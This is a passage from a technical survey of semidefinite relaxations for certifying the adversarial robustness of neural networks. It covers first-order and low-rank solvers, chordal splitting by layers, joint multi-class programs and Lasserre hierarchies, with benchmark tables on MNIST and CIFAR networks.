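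This works because the Lagrangian combines values from different units only through the network's weighted sums. The forward pass multiplies by the weight matrices W, the backward pass multiplies by their transposes, and every other operation acts on one entry at a time. A convolutional layer can run as a convolution without being unrolled into a huge matrix. Memory use is proportional to the number of activations times the number of Lanczos iterations.

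On a convolutional network, 200 Lanczos iterations took about 0.1 seconds, while an exact eigenvalue decomposition took 5 minutes. With the exact method, the 150,000 steps allowed for such a network would take almost a year and a half.

Lanczos iteration searches only some of the possible vectors, so it can overestimate the smallest eigenvalue but not underestimate it. An overestimate can make δ too small and the bound tighter than is valid. On one CIFAR-10 network, the Lanczos bound differed from the exact one by 0.14 on average, while the average distance between the verified bound and the best attack was 0.60. Dathathri and colleagues therefore compute every reported bound with an exact decomposition. This does require storing the matrix, which takes about 800 megabytes for 10,000 activations. For networks too large for an exact decomposition, they suggest using known bounds on the Lanczos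 error that hold with high probability.

### The algorithm

The complete procedure has five steps:

1. Compute activation bounds with interval arithmetic or linear bound propagation, and rescale the activations.
2. Set λ = 0, κ_i = |g_i| for i ≥ 1, and κ₀ = Σ|g_i|. For a linear margin, this gives the bound that follows from the activation bounds alone.
3. Find v* by Lanczos iteration. Holding v* fixed, compute f and its gradient with respect to λ and κ.
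4. Update the multipliers with an adaptive gradient method such as Adam, set negative entries to zero, and return to step 3 until the bound is below zero or the step limit is reached.
5. Compute the exact smallest eigenvalue for the final multipliers, repair them and report the bound.

In the two-neuron example with ε = 1, step 2 gives the interval bound of 4, and the later steps can lower it to the semidefinite optimum of 2.41. If several eigenvectors share the smallest eigenvalue, f has a kink, and any of them gives a usable direction. Some multipliers are sensitive to step size. On one fully connected network, the gradient for the quadratic ReLU constraints was around 1,000 while the best multipliers were around 0.01, so Dathathri and colleagues used a learning rate ten times smaller for these multipliers.

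### How well SDP-FO verifies larger networks

The main experiments used 500 test images per network. CNN-A has two convolutional layers and about 10,000 activations. CNN-B is wider, with about 20,000 activations and ten times as many parameters. "Mixed" training averages the losses on clean and attacked images. All figures are percentages.

| Network and training | Data and ε | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Verified by SDP-FO | Verified by LP |
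|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary | MNIST, 0.05 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
| CNN-A, adversarial | MNIST, 0.1 | 99.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| CNN-A, mixed | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| CNN-A, mixed, larger training radius | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.8 | 55.6 | 47.8 | 26.8 |
| CNN-B, adversarial | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |
| CNN-B, adversarial, larger training radius | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 20.4 |

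On one graphics processor (GPU), verifying each instance took at most about 15 minutes for a fully connected network and about 3 hours for a convolutional one, though most instances finished sooner. Training the networks against attacks about twice as large as those used in the test made them easier to verify but lowered their clean accuracy.

The gap between PGD accuracy and verified accuracy is much wider on CNN-B than on CNN-A. With adversarial training at the standard radius, it is 31 points on CNN-B and about 14 on CNN-A. The gap grew further in preliminary experiments on still larger networks. The solver still ran on those networks but returned loose bounds, so memory was not the limit.

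A loose bound can come from the relaxation or from a solver that stops short of the optimum. Dathathri and colleagues measured the two effects separately on ten images, using a fully connected network small enough for MOSEK to find the relaxation's optimum. SDP-FO's bound was 0.10 above that optimum on average, and the optimum was 0.80 above the best attack, so the relaxation was the main problem on that network. Computing the activation bounds with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic raised the network's verified accuracy from 83.0% to 91.2%, close to its PGD accuracy of 93.4%. No such comparison exists for CNN-B. The solver may contribute more to the looseness there, because errors in the eigenvalue matter more as the network grows.

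For the quadratic stability property mentioned earlier, Dathathri and colleagues tested an image decoder with about 10,000 activations on 100 MNIST digits. The attacker could change each number in a digit's code by up to α standard deviations. The decoded image had to stay within a squared distance of 40.97 from the original, the median squared distance from a digit to the nearest one with a different label. SDP-FO verified half the digits at α of roughly 0.5, compared with roughly 0.01 for interval arithmetic. Each instance took less than seven hours.

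The same rewriting works for Lipschitz constants. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) turned the LipSDP program into an eigenvalue problem for first-order methods, aiming to handle networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), however, LipSDP methods, including first-order ones, generally remain much less scalable than multiplying the norms of the weight matrices. For control, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) combine scalable Lipschitz estimates with matrix conditions on the controlled system in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*. The size of these conditions depends on the widths of the network's last two layers but not on its depth.

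### Low-rank factorisation

Chiu and Zhang apply Burer–Monteiro factorisation to the 2018 program, as the low-rank solver does for the doubly non-negative program. They write P = VVᵀ, as in the geometric picture of the relaxation, but give V only r columns and optimise the entries of V instead of those of P. For the MNIST classifier with 200 hidden units, P has almost a million entries, while V with ten columns has 9,850.

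With one column, every vector is an ordinary number and the problem is the original verification problem. It becomes the full semidefinite relaxation when there are as many columns as rows. The largest margin never falls as the number of columns, r, grows, so a small r gives a relaxation at least as tight as the full one. However, finding the global maximum of this nonconvex problem is NP-hard in general.

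A standard nonlinear solver finds a point V where no small allowed change increases the margin to first order. This point alone proves nothing about the network, because its margin may be below the relaxation's maximum.

### Turning a local solution into a proof

The proof comes from the multipliers that the solver returns along with V. The problems for all values of r share the same dual, so multipliers found with a few columns also give a bound for the full relaxation. Together with a number d, they define a matrix S for which

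vᵀSv = d − L(x, λ), with v = (1, x).

If S ⪰ 0, the margin is at most d. If the smallest eigenvalue of S is −δ, the margin is at most d + δR², where R² is an upper limit on the sum of the squares of all entries of v. SDP-FO makes the same correction, using N + 1 as its limit on that sum. The certified bound comes from the dual of the full relaxation, so it can match that relaxation's bound but never be tighter than it, even though the low-rank problem itself may be tighter.

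At a first-order optimal V, the returned multipliers satisfy SV = 0. If S ⪰ 0 as well, the bound d equals the margin at V, which proves that V is globally optimal for the full relaxation.

If S has a negative eigenvalue, the algorithm appends a column of zeros to V, which leaves P unchanged, and then moves the new column a short way along the corresponding eigenvector. Under a condition described below, this raises the margin, and the solver restarts from the new point. In Chiu and Zhang's tests, at most ten columns were enough to reduce the difference between the margin at V and the certified bound to about 10⁻⁸. A guarantee can require on the order of √n columns, where n is the number of inputs and hidden units, and using that many loses much of the saving in variables.

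The two-neuron example with ε = 1 shows why extra columns help. With one column, the best total is 2, for example at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. With a second column, **x**₂ can move away from **e** in a perpendicular direction. At length t, the two units can reach a total of

1 + √(1 + t²),

which is approximately 2 + t²/2 for small t. Hence the old solution is now a saddle point. The total rises to 2.41 at t = 1, the optimum of the full relaxation. Multipliers of 0.71 on each ReLU equation, 0.85 on the limit 1 − x₁² ≥ 0 and 0.35 on 1 − x₂² ≥ 0 prove that no further column can raise it.

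Chiu and Zhang proved that this procedure works if the relaxed weighted sum of every hidden unit has nonzero components both along **e** and perpendicular to it. The multipliers are then unique. If V is globally optimal and has enough columns to represent a solution of the full relaxation, the multipliers certify that V is optimal. If V is not optimal for the full relaxation, they give a direction of improvement.

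As stated, this condition, which Chiu and Zhang call mild, excludes rank-one solutions, where the vectors have no component perpendicular to **e** and the relaxation is exact. For an active unit in such a solution, the constraints z ≥ a and z(z − a) = 0 block movement in the same direction, so one multiplier can partly replace the other. The multipliers the solver returns may then fail to make S ⪰ 0. Zhang and colleagues had to search for suitable multipliers in the doubly non-negative program because of a similar ambiguity. The bound is valid whether or not S ⪰ 0, so the only risk from this ambiguity is failing to find a proof.

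### Results of the low-rank method

Chiu and Zhang ran their tests on a laptop. In the earlier ℓ2 comparison, their method certified 76.2% of images on the adversarially trained MNIST network at a radius of 1.0, and 77.4% survived PGD. For the same network, the table adds results for larger radii and ℓ∞ attacks, along with the average time per image, again using 1,000 images.

| Attack and radius | Survived PGD | Low-rank method | α,β-CROWN |
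|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 672 (24 s) |
| ℓ2, 1.3 | 614 | 569 (38 s) | 399 (94 s) |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 248 (138 s) |
| ℓ∞, 0.10 | 831 | 791 (87 s) | 791 (2 s) |
| ℓ∞, 0.13 | 731 | 632 (102 s) | 673 (11 s) |
| ℓ∞, 0.15 | 626 | 484 (127 s) | 535 (22 s) |

The low-rank method's advantage over α,β-CROWN is large for ℓ2 attacks but disappears for ℓ∞ attacks. On the two networks trained in other ways, the method certified up to 37 more images than α,β-CROWN under ℓ∞ attacks but took far longer.

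SDP-FO was also tested on the adversarially trained network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The number of images it verified was 94% of the number that survived PGD, compared with 95% for the low-rank method, though the two methods were tested on different sets of images. The two solvers thus verify small networks about equally well, but only SDP-FO has results on networks with 10,000 or more activations.

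Chiu and Zhang also tried networks with four, six and nine hidden layers of 100 units. Without activation bounds on the hidden layers, their bound became loose at six layers and looser than the best linear relaxation at nine. With those bounds, it stayed well below the linear one at every depth. This is strong evidence against Ueda and colleagues' recommendation to drop the hidden-layer bounds to help interior-point solvers converge.

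### GPU solvers of 2025 and 2026

General-purpose semidefinite solvers have started to combine low-rank factorisation with GPUs. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes cuLoRADS, which factors the matrix as VVᵀ and penalises violated constraints while adjusting their multipliers. cuLoRADS solved certain programs with 170 million rows within minutes. *cuHALLaR* (2025) presents another low-rank GPU solver and explains that GPUs suit first-order methods because they multiply matrices and vectors in parallel.

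Solvers may not reach such sizes on verification problems. The fastest results depend on sparse data and low-rank solutions, but a fully connected layer has a dense weight matrix and every ReLU adds inequalities. A verifier would also have to check or repair the returned multipliers before using them as a proof.

Recent verification work has mostly kept using established solvers. Boyer and colleagues ran their 2026 method in MOSEK on a 64-core processor. They describe GPU solvers as promising and plan to try a conic bundle method, which builds a model of the dual objective from earlier gradients. *A One-Factorization Predictor-Corrector Long-Step Arc-Search Method and a Curvature-Amplified Variant* (2026) includes 36 verification programs among its tests, but it presents an interior-point method, and the main matrices have only 65 to 129 rows.

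## How does the layer structure split one large matrix into small ones?

The solvers in the previous section avoid storing P. Another option is to keep an ordinary interior-point solver but replace the one large matrix with several small ones. This works because P ⪰ 0 is the only constraint that links non-neighbouring layers.

For a network with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of 100 units, the matrix P has 1,585 rows and about 1.26 million distinct entries. Roughly 759,000 of these are products of values from non-adjacent layers, such as an input and a unit in the second hidden layer. Only the condition P ⪰ 0 involves these entries, so it is enough to guarantee that suitable values exist without computing them.

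### Chordal graphs and the completion theorem

This guarantee comes from graph theory. Consider a graph with one vertex for each row of P and an edge between two vertices if the program uses the corresponding entry. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, and it is maximal if no larger clique contains it. A chord of a cycle is an edge between two vertices that are not next to each other on the cycle. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord.

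Suppose we know only the diagonal of a symmetric matrix and the entries that correspond to edges of the graph. The survey *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* gives a 1984 theorem for filling in the rest. If the graph is chordal, we can choose the missing entries to make the matrix positive semidefinite exactly when the block for each maximal clique is positive semidefinite. The one large condition is then equivalent to several small ones on overlapping blocks.

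The survey's example is the matrix with rows

(2, 1, ?), (1, ½, 1), (?, 1, 2).

The two known blocks, one with rows (2, 1) and (1, ½) and the other with rows (½, 1) and (1, 2), are both positive semidefinite, so a positive semidefinite completion exists. Filling in 2 gives one, but filling in 0 does not.

In a layered network, each maximal clique consists of the constant 1 and two neighbouring layers. The block for each clique lists the dot products of a set of vectors, and these small blocks are enough because the sets can be joined into one. The first block covers the constant, the inputs and the first hidden layer, and the second covers the constant and the first two hidden layers. If the blocks agree on the entries they share, the shared vectors have the same lengths and angles in both sets, so rotating or reflecting the whole second set can make them coincide. The dot products of the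 combined set then supply the missing entries of the large matrix. The same step attaches the third hidden layer, and so on.

This argument fails if the layers form a ring. For example, suppose four unit vectors must have a dot product of 1 between the first and second, the second and third, and the third and fourth, but −1 between the fourth and first. Each requirement can be met on its own. But unit vectors with a dot product of 1 are equal, so the first three requirements make all four vectors equal, and the last product would also have to be 1. The theorem does not apply here because a ring of four vertices has no chord.

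### One matrix for each pair of layers

Batten and colleagues applied the theorem to the 2018 program with the triangle inequalities added. They use one matrix P_i for each pair of neighbouring layers, built from the vector (1, xⁱ, xⁱ⁺¹). In the example, the single matrix of order 1,585 becomes

- one matrix of order 1 + 784 + 100 = 885, for the inputs and the first hidden layer;
- seven matrices of order 1 + 100 + 100 = 201, for the other pairs.

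Matrices for successive pairs of layers must agree on every entry they share. These entries represent the values, squares and products of the units in the common layer. With these constraints, the optimum is the same as for the single matrix.

The work of inverting a matrix grows as the cube of its order, and the split reduces the total work of inversion by a factor of about 5. The matrix of order 885 accounts for 92% of the remaining work. An extra hidden layer of 100 units now adds about 1%, but the split does not reduce the work added by a wide layer or a large input.

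The agreement constraints add 5,150 equations for each shared layer of 100 units, or about 36,000 for the whole network, which raises the total number of constraints from about 4,700 to 41,000. If a solver treats its linear system as dense, storing half of the matrix H then takes 6.6 gigabytes instead of 88 megabytes. Zhang (2017) showed that solving the dual of the split program keeps this system sparse, with a pattern that follows the tree of cliques, which is a chain for a layered network. Batten and colleagues instead merge some neighbouring matrices, which gives larger blocks but fewer equations.

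They also tested a looser version, FastSDP, which requires the matrices to agree only on the values of the shared units, not on their squares and products. This reduces the number of equations in the example from 36,000 to 700. The bound is still at least as tight as the linear one.

The table gives the percentage of the first 100 MNIST test images that each method verified and the average solver time per image. The radius is 0.1 for the first three networks, 0.026 for those with layers of 100 units and 0.015 for those with layers of 200. The times for the 2018 program are averages over three images.

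| Network | Survived PGD | 2018 program | Layer-based | FastSDP | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 94 | 3,974 s | 91 (160 s) | 72 (81 s) | 65 |
| LP-trained | 80 | 2,453 s | 80 (12 s) | – | 79 |
| Gradient-trained | 84 | 17,726 s | 84 (3,392 s) | – | 35 |
| 5 hidden layers of 100 | 91 | 2,456 s | 75 (545 s) | 24 (31 s) | 21 |
| 8 hidden layers of 100 | 86 | 2,386 s | 35 (470 s) | 18 (39 s) | 18 |
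| 5 hidden layers of 200 | 96 | 16,030 s | 92 (2,133 s) | 33 (89 s) | 30 |
| 8 hidden layers of 200 | 91 | 19,698 s | 42 (1,874 s) | 27 (131 s) | 27 |

The split cannot explain all of the speed-up. The LP-trained and gradient-trained networks have only one hidden layer, so there is nothing to split, yet the new program was 200 times faster on the LP-trained network and 5 times faster on the gradient-trained one. Much of that gain probably comes from deleting the rows and columns of inactive units, which the triangle inequalities allow without changing the optimum. Batten and colleagues also replaced the general modelling software with their own conversion, because that software did not use the layer structure.

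FastSDP verified hardly more images than the linear relaxation on the deeper networks. It still uses the activation bounds to limit the squares in each layer, but it leaves out what the previous layer implies about those squares. Most of the semidefinite relaxation's advantage on these networks therefore depends on the computationally demanding equations.

Since the split leaves the bound unchanged, the relaxation still loosens with depth. On the two networks with eight hidden layers, two linear methods that go beyond the triangle relaxation did slightly better than the layer-based program. They verified 37% and 38% on the narrower network and 51% and 53% on the wider one, according to figures that Batten and colleagues took from earlier papers.

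### Constraints that break the pattern

A new constraint does not enlarge the blocks if it uses only products within one pair of neighbouring layers, so Lan and colleagues could add RLT cuts to the layer-based program. A constraint that multiplies values from distant layers adds edges to the graph, and the blocks must grow to include them.

Some of DeepSDP's couplings between neurons break the layer pattern. The coupling of units i and j contains the product of the output z_j and the weighted sum a_i, which depends on the layer before unit i. If both units are in the same layer, the product involves only two neighbouring layers. If unit j is one layer further on, the product spans three. In tests by Fazlyab and colleagues, only couplings between different layers tightened the bound, so the useful couplings are the ones that break the pattern. The doubly non-negative relaxation has a similar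 problem, because it requires every entry of P to be nonnegative, including those that link distant layers. A split version can keep this condition inside each block, but it may be looser than the original.

### Splitting DeepSDP

DeepSDP searches over multipliers, so its sparsity takes a different form. The matrix M = M_in + M_mid + M_out has zeros where the constraints multiply nothing, and the program requires −M ⪰ 0. The theorem for this case is the dual of the completion theorem. A matrix with zeros outside a chordal pattern is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each of which is zero outside one maximal clique. For instance, the matrix with rows

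(2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 2)

is the sum of a block with rows (2, 1), (1, ½) in the upper left corner and a block with rows (½, 1), (1, 2) in the lower right corner. The blocks overlap in the middle entry, and the solver has to decide how to divide that entry between them.

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification*, used this structure to speed up DeepSDP without losing accuracy. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, extended the approach to polynomial multipliers, which can give tighter bounds. Multipliers of the lowest order give the same bounds as DeepSDP. Newton and Papachristodoulou left out the couplings between neurons because these would destroy the sparsity.

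Their tests used random networks and a time limit of 1,000 seconds. With eight ReLU units per layer, DeepSDP was fast on shallow networks, but its time grew more quickly with depth than that of the lowest-order sparse method. On networks with 100 layers, their own method without sparsity exceeded the limit when layers had more than two units. The sparse version handled wider layers and scaled better than DeepSDP.

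Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, point out that the 2021 formulation allows conditions only on the output. DeepSDP also allows conditions that relate the output to the input, such as ‖f(x)‖ ≤ κ‖x‖. These conditions link the first and last layers, which turns the chain of layers into a ring. A chordal extension fixes this by treating some zero entries as if they could be nonzero until every long cycle has a chord. Xue and colleagues add the last hidden layer to every clique and prove that the resulting program, Chordal-DeepSDP, is equivalent to DeepSDP. For the network with eight hidden layers of 100, Chordal-DeepSDP has one matrix of order 985 and six of order 301.

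A second version, Chordal-DeepSDP-2, sets the added entries back to zero in each block and splits the blocks again. The largest conditions in the middle of the network then involve only two neighbouring layers and the constant. The formula in the paper also removes the products of the last two hidden layers, presumably by mistake, since the ReLU constraints need them.

Any proof from the second version is valid for DeepSDP. Xue and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that anything DeepSDP can prove, the second version can prove too. This holds if the condition concerns only the output, because the graph is then chordal without added edges and the decomposition theorem applies directly. If the condition includes the input, the matrix's zero entries can leave a long cycle without a chord in the graph, so the theorem does not guarantee it.

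The experiments used networks that predict the motion of a cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole) 0.05 seconds ahead. Feeding a network's output back into it gives a deeper network that predicts further ahead. One of the networks had four hidden layers of 40 units, so predicting three steps ahead takes a network with 12 hidden layers, which gives a matrix of order 485. DeepSDP ran out of memory on this problem, using a server with 692 gigabytes.

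Xue and colleagues then found that converting DeepSDP to its dual before calling MOSEK often made it more than ten times faster. The converted program handled the deeper networks and was more than three times as fast as Chordal-DeepSDP. It also beat Chordal-DeepSDP-2 on shallow networks, though Chordal-DeepSDP-2 scaled best in tests of up to 30 steps, or 120 hidden layers.

The paper calls the effect of the conversion surprising because MOSEK works on the primal and dual problems together. The conversion probably helps by reducing the number of equations. If the solver treats M as an unknown matrix, it needs one equation for each of M's roughly 118,000 distinct entries, and storing half of H takes 56 gigabytes. In the converted program, it needs only one equation per multiplier. Part of the chordal methods' original advantage therefore probably came from an inefficient formulation of DeepSDP.

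The split also helps with Lipschitz bounds. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (2022) applies it to LipSDP and reports that it loses no accuracy and saves more computation in deeper networks.

### One program for all wrong classes

The split makes each program smaller, but a verifier still needs a separate program for every wrong class. Boyer and colleagues combine them by adding a selector variable β_j for each wrong class j:

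maximise Σ_j β_j f_j(x) − f_ȳ(x), with every β_j equal to 0 or 1 and Σ_j β_j = 1.

The best choice sets β_j = 1 for the class with the largest margin, so the maximum is the largest of the separate maxima. If an upper bound on this maximum is negative, the image is robust against every class.

The scores are linear in the last hidden layer, so the objective contains only products of two variables. The condition that β_j is 0 or 1 is also quadratic, because it can be written as β_j² = β_j. Only the last of the small matrices needs to include the selectors. In the example with layers of 100, this raises its order from 201 to 210 for ten classes and to 300 for a hundred. The activation bounds can also rule out some classes in advance. A wrong class can never be the worst case if its highest possible score is below another wrong class's lowest possible score.

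In the relaxation, the selectors can take fractional values and mix several classes. A solution for one class usually also satisfies the joint program when that class's selector is set to 1, so with the same constraints the joint bound is generally no tighter than the worst of the separate bounds. One family of added cuts is an exception, since it requires the selected class to outscore the other wrong classes. The joint program's main advantage is that solving one program instead of many leaves time for more RLT cuts.

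### Removing neurons that are always active

Boyer and colleagues shrink the matrices further by removing stable active units. Such a unit equals its weighted sum, so they substitute that sum wherever the unit appears. They repeat this until only unstable units and network inputs remain. If half the units in each layer are stable and active and the rest are unstable, a matrix of order 201 shrinks to order 101, and inverting it takes about an eighth of the work.

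Unlike deleting inactive units, this step weakens the relaxation. Suppose an unstable unit z receives input from an active unit in the previous layer. After the substitution, the ReLU equation for z multiplies z by values from earlier layers, and the small matrices have no entries for these products. Boyer and colleagues replace each product with linear bounds. If z lies between 0 and u_z and the earlier value x lies between l and u, then

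lz ≤ zx ≤ uz,

and two further bounds follow from the upper limit u_z. The ReLU equation thus becomes four inequalities. The paper prints the upper and lower bounds the wrong way round, which matters to anyone who wants to reimplement the method.

In tests, removing active units cut the time for the joint program by more than 60% when there were at least 1.5 times as many active units as unstable ones. The bound also worsened less when more units were stable.

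The table compares the joint program with two methods that solve one program per wrong class. It shows how many of the correctly classified images each method certified and the average time per image. The joint program included all the RLT cuts on the first and third networks and 60% of them on the second.

| Network | ε | Joint program | Separate, 10% of RLT cuts | Separate, layer-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
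| MNIST, 8 hidden layers of 100 | 0.026 | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 41 of 96 (3,699 s) | 41 of 96 (559 s) |
| MNIST, 8 hidden layers of 200 | 0.015 | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 56 of 100 (12,184 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) |
| CIFAR-100, fully connected | 0.001 | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) | – (92,776 s) | – (72,136 s) |

On the first network, the joint program certified fewer images than the layer-based method and took ten times as long. Boyer and colleagues attribute at least part of the shortfall to removing active units, which lowered the joint program's certification rate more than the other methods' rates. On the second network, the joint program certified 15 more images than the layer-based method but took more than five times as long. It was faster than the method with RLT cuts, which certified no more images than the layer-based method on either MNIST network. Lan and colleagues had found a large benefit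 from these cuts, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable because Boyer and colleagues trained their own versions of the networks and tested images from the training set.

The strongest evidence for the joint program comes from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The joint program took about 35 minutes per image, while the separate programs took 20 hours or more on the single image tested. In a further test with 5 to 67 classes, the joint program's time stayed roughly constant while the separate programs' time rose.

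The 121 certified images are a modest result. The network classified only 139 of the 1,000 test images correctly, its verified accuracy is 12.1%, and the radius is a hundredth of the one in the 2018 MNIST tests. The comparison includes only semidefinite methods, so it does not show whether the joint program can compete with linear bounds and branch and bound on problems with many classes.

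## What do higher-order polynomial relaxations add?

The cuts described earlier tighten the Shor relaxation with hand-picked constraints. The Lasserre hierarchy, from polynomial optimisation, tightens it systematically through an infinite sequence of SDPs whose bounds approach the true optimum. The Shor relaxation is the first level. The second level is too large for most networks, so researchers have focused on relaxations that use only part of it.

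### Moments

A monomial is a product of variables, and its degree is the number of factors. For example, x₁x₂ has degree 2 and x₁²z has degree 3. If we draw inputs at random from some distribution and run them through the network, the average value of a monomial is its moment.

The entries of the Shor relaxation's matrix P are candidate moments, where P[ab] represents the average of ab. Any distribution over real inputs gives a matrix that satisfies the constraints, but some matrices satisfy them without coming from any distribution. Higher-order relaxations exclude more of these matrices by including moments of higher degree.

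For a network, every constraint has degree one or two. Let m be the vector of all monomials of degree at most k, and w the vector of those of degree at most k − 1. Level k treats the moments up to degree 2k as unknowns and requires that

- the moment of the constant 1 is 1;
- the matrix of averages of mmᵀ is positive semidefinite;
- for every inequality g ≥ 0, the matrix of averages of g·wwᵀ is positive semidefinite;
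- for every equation h = 0, the average of h times any monomial of degree at most 2k − 2 is zero.

At level 1, w contains only the constant 1, and these conditions reduce to the Shor relaxation.

Level 2 counters the cancellation of errors described earlier. The ReLU equation is h = 0, where h = z(z − a). Level 1 requires only that the average of h is zero. Since h² has degree 4, level 2 also requires the average of h² to be zero. If the moments came from a real distribution, this would force every point to satisfy the equation. They need not come from one, so the relaxation can still be loose.

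### Sums of squares and convergence

The dual of each level searches for a proof in the form of an identity. To prove that an output f never exceeds d, it looks for

d − f = σ₀ + Σ_i σ_i g_i + Σ_j ψ_j h_j,

where σ₀ and every σ_i are sums of squared polynomials, the ψ_j are arbitrary polynomials, and no term has a degree above 2k. The right-hand side is nonnegative wherever the constraints hold, so f ≤ d there. The certificate worked by hand in the section on robust control is a level-1 identity, because it multiplies the constraints only by constants. Higher levels can multiply them by polynomials.

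Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, state a convergence theorem that Lasserre proved in 2001. If the constraints include a ball, M − ‖v‖² ≥ 0 for some number M, the bounds converge to the true optimum as the level k grows. Verification problems can easily meet this condition because the inputs are bounded, so the activations are too, and these bounds give a suitable M. The theorem does not specify how large k must be.

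Some finite level gives the exact answer for almost all polynomial problems, but ReLU networks can be exceptions. In the two-neuron example with ε = 1, the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2, but no level has an identity that proves a bound of exactly 2. At the worst-case input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the first unit's weighted sum is 0. If z₁ is raised from 0 to a small positive number t and everything else stays fixed, all the inequalities still hold and the ReLU equation is off by only t². The right-hand side of the identity can therefore fall below zero by at most a constant multiple of t², but the left-hand side, 2 − z₁ − z₂, equals −t, so the two sides can't be equal when t is small. A high enough level can still prove any bound above 2, which is enough for verification unless the margin is exactly zero.

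### A gap that level 2 closes

A simpler example uses a unit that outputs the sign of its input. Let x₁, x₂ and y each be 1 or −1, with y = sign(x₁ + x₂). Two quadratic constraints describe the unit:

y² = 1 and y(x₁ + x₂) ≥ 0.

If x₁ + x₂ = 0, they allow either sign. The task is to minimise y − x₁ − x₂ + 1, and checking the possible cases shows that the minimum is 0.

Level 1 replaces the three variables with vectors of length 1. The constraint on the unit only requires that **y**·(**x**₁ + **x**₂) ≥ 0, so **x**₁ and **x**₂ can tilt together away from **e**, with **y** perpendicular to both. The coordinates of **x**₁, **x**₂ and **y** along **e** are then 0.89, 0.89 and −0.45, which gives a lower bound of 1 − √5, or about −1.24.

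Level 2 gives the exact answer, because the following identity holds whenever all three variables are ±1:

y − x₁ − x₂ + 1 = ¼(1 − y)²·y(x₁ + x₂) + ⅛(1 + y)²(1 − x₁)² + ⅛(1 + y)²(1 − x₂)².

Every term on the right is nonnegative. The first term multiplies the constraint by a square, which level 1 does not allow. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, 2024) derives a general version of this identity for sign units with any number of inputs.

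A linear relaxation also gives 0 here, since the standard linear constraints on a sign unit include y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1. Yang and colleagues proved that for every such network with at least two hidden layers, level 1 is looser than the linear relaxation for some linear objective, while level 2 is always at least as tight as the linear relaxation.

### The size of the second level

With n variables, the level-k matrix has one row for each monomial of degree at most k, so the level-2 matrix has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 rows.

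| Network | Variables | Rows at level 1 | Rows at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-neuron example | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 inputs, 2 hidden layers of 10 | 30 | 31 | 496 |
| 784 inputs, 1 hidden layer of 500 | 1,284 | 1,285 | 826,255 |

Storing half of the last matrix would take 2.7 terabytes. An interior-point solver that can handle 3,000 rows could solve level 2 only for networks with at most 75 inputs and hidden units in total.

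A sparse version of the hierarchy uses a smaller matrix for each group of variables that appear together in the constraints, much like the splitting by layers in the previous section. It still converges if the groups overlap in a suitable pattern and each has its own ball constraint. For a network with one hidden layer, a natural group contains one hidden unit and all the inputs, because the unit's weighted sum depends on every input. With 784 inputs, each level-2 matrix would still have 309,291 rows.

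The polynomial method of Newton and Papachristodoulou from the previous section belongs to this family. Yang and colleagues point out that its groups grow with the number of inputs. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) also use a sparse second-level relaxation.

### Adding part of the second level

Chen and colleagues designed a partial second level for bounding Lipschitz constants. They maximise the size of the network's gradient, which depends on the slope u of each ReLU. The slope is 0 or 1 according to the sign of the weighted sum a, and two polynomial constraints describe it:

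u(u − 1) = 0 and (u − ½)a ≥ 0.

When changes to the input are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the gradient is the sum of its entries' absolute values. The program expresses this sum by multiplying each entry by a variable t_i between −1 and 1 and maximising the total of the products.

Only the constraints a = Wx + b involve many variables at once. The method treats each a as a separate variable and applies these equations only at level 1. It adds level-2 conditions for pairs of variables, (x_i, t_i) for each input and (u_j, a_j) for each hidden unit, and each pair needs a matrix with six rows. For a network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, the program has one level-1 matrix with 2,569 rows and 1,284 of these six-row matrices. The full second level would need a matrix with 3.3 million rows. The book *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022), by Magron and Wang, has a chapter on this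 approach.

On the gradient-trained MNIST network from the 2018 experiments, the method lowered the global Lipschitz bound for one class score from 17.85 to 14.56. Random sampling showed the true constant is at least 9.69, so the extra conditions closed at least 40% of the gap to the true constant. The computation took about four times as long as level 1, and a competing hierarchy of linear programs ran out of memory.

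A Lipschitz bound that covers the whole input range can certify many images at once. Chen and colleagues computed one bound for each pair of classes and checked all 10,000 test images with simple arithmetic. At ε = 0.1 they certified 67.6% of them, compared with 65% for the gradient certificate used in training. The 2018 program certified 80% of a random sample of test images, but it requires solving new SDPs for every image.

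With a second hidden layer, the gradient contains products of slopes from both layers, so the objective has degree 3 and level 1 no longer contains the necessary moments. The researchers added more small matrices to supply them.

*A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) generalises the idea. The user chooses the size of each subset of variables and the number of subsets per constraint, and the program adds level-2 conditions only for those subsets. A subset of eight variables adds a matrix of 45 rows. There is no known rule for choosing the best subsets. In a small comparison on a graph-cutting problem, random choice gave the best bound more often than any of the seven deliberate rules.

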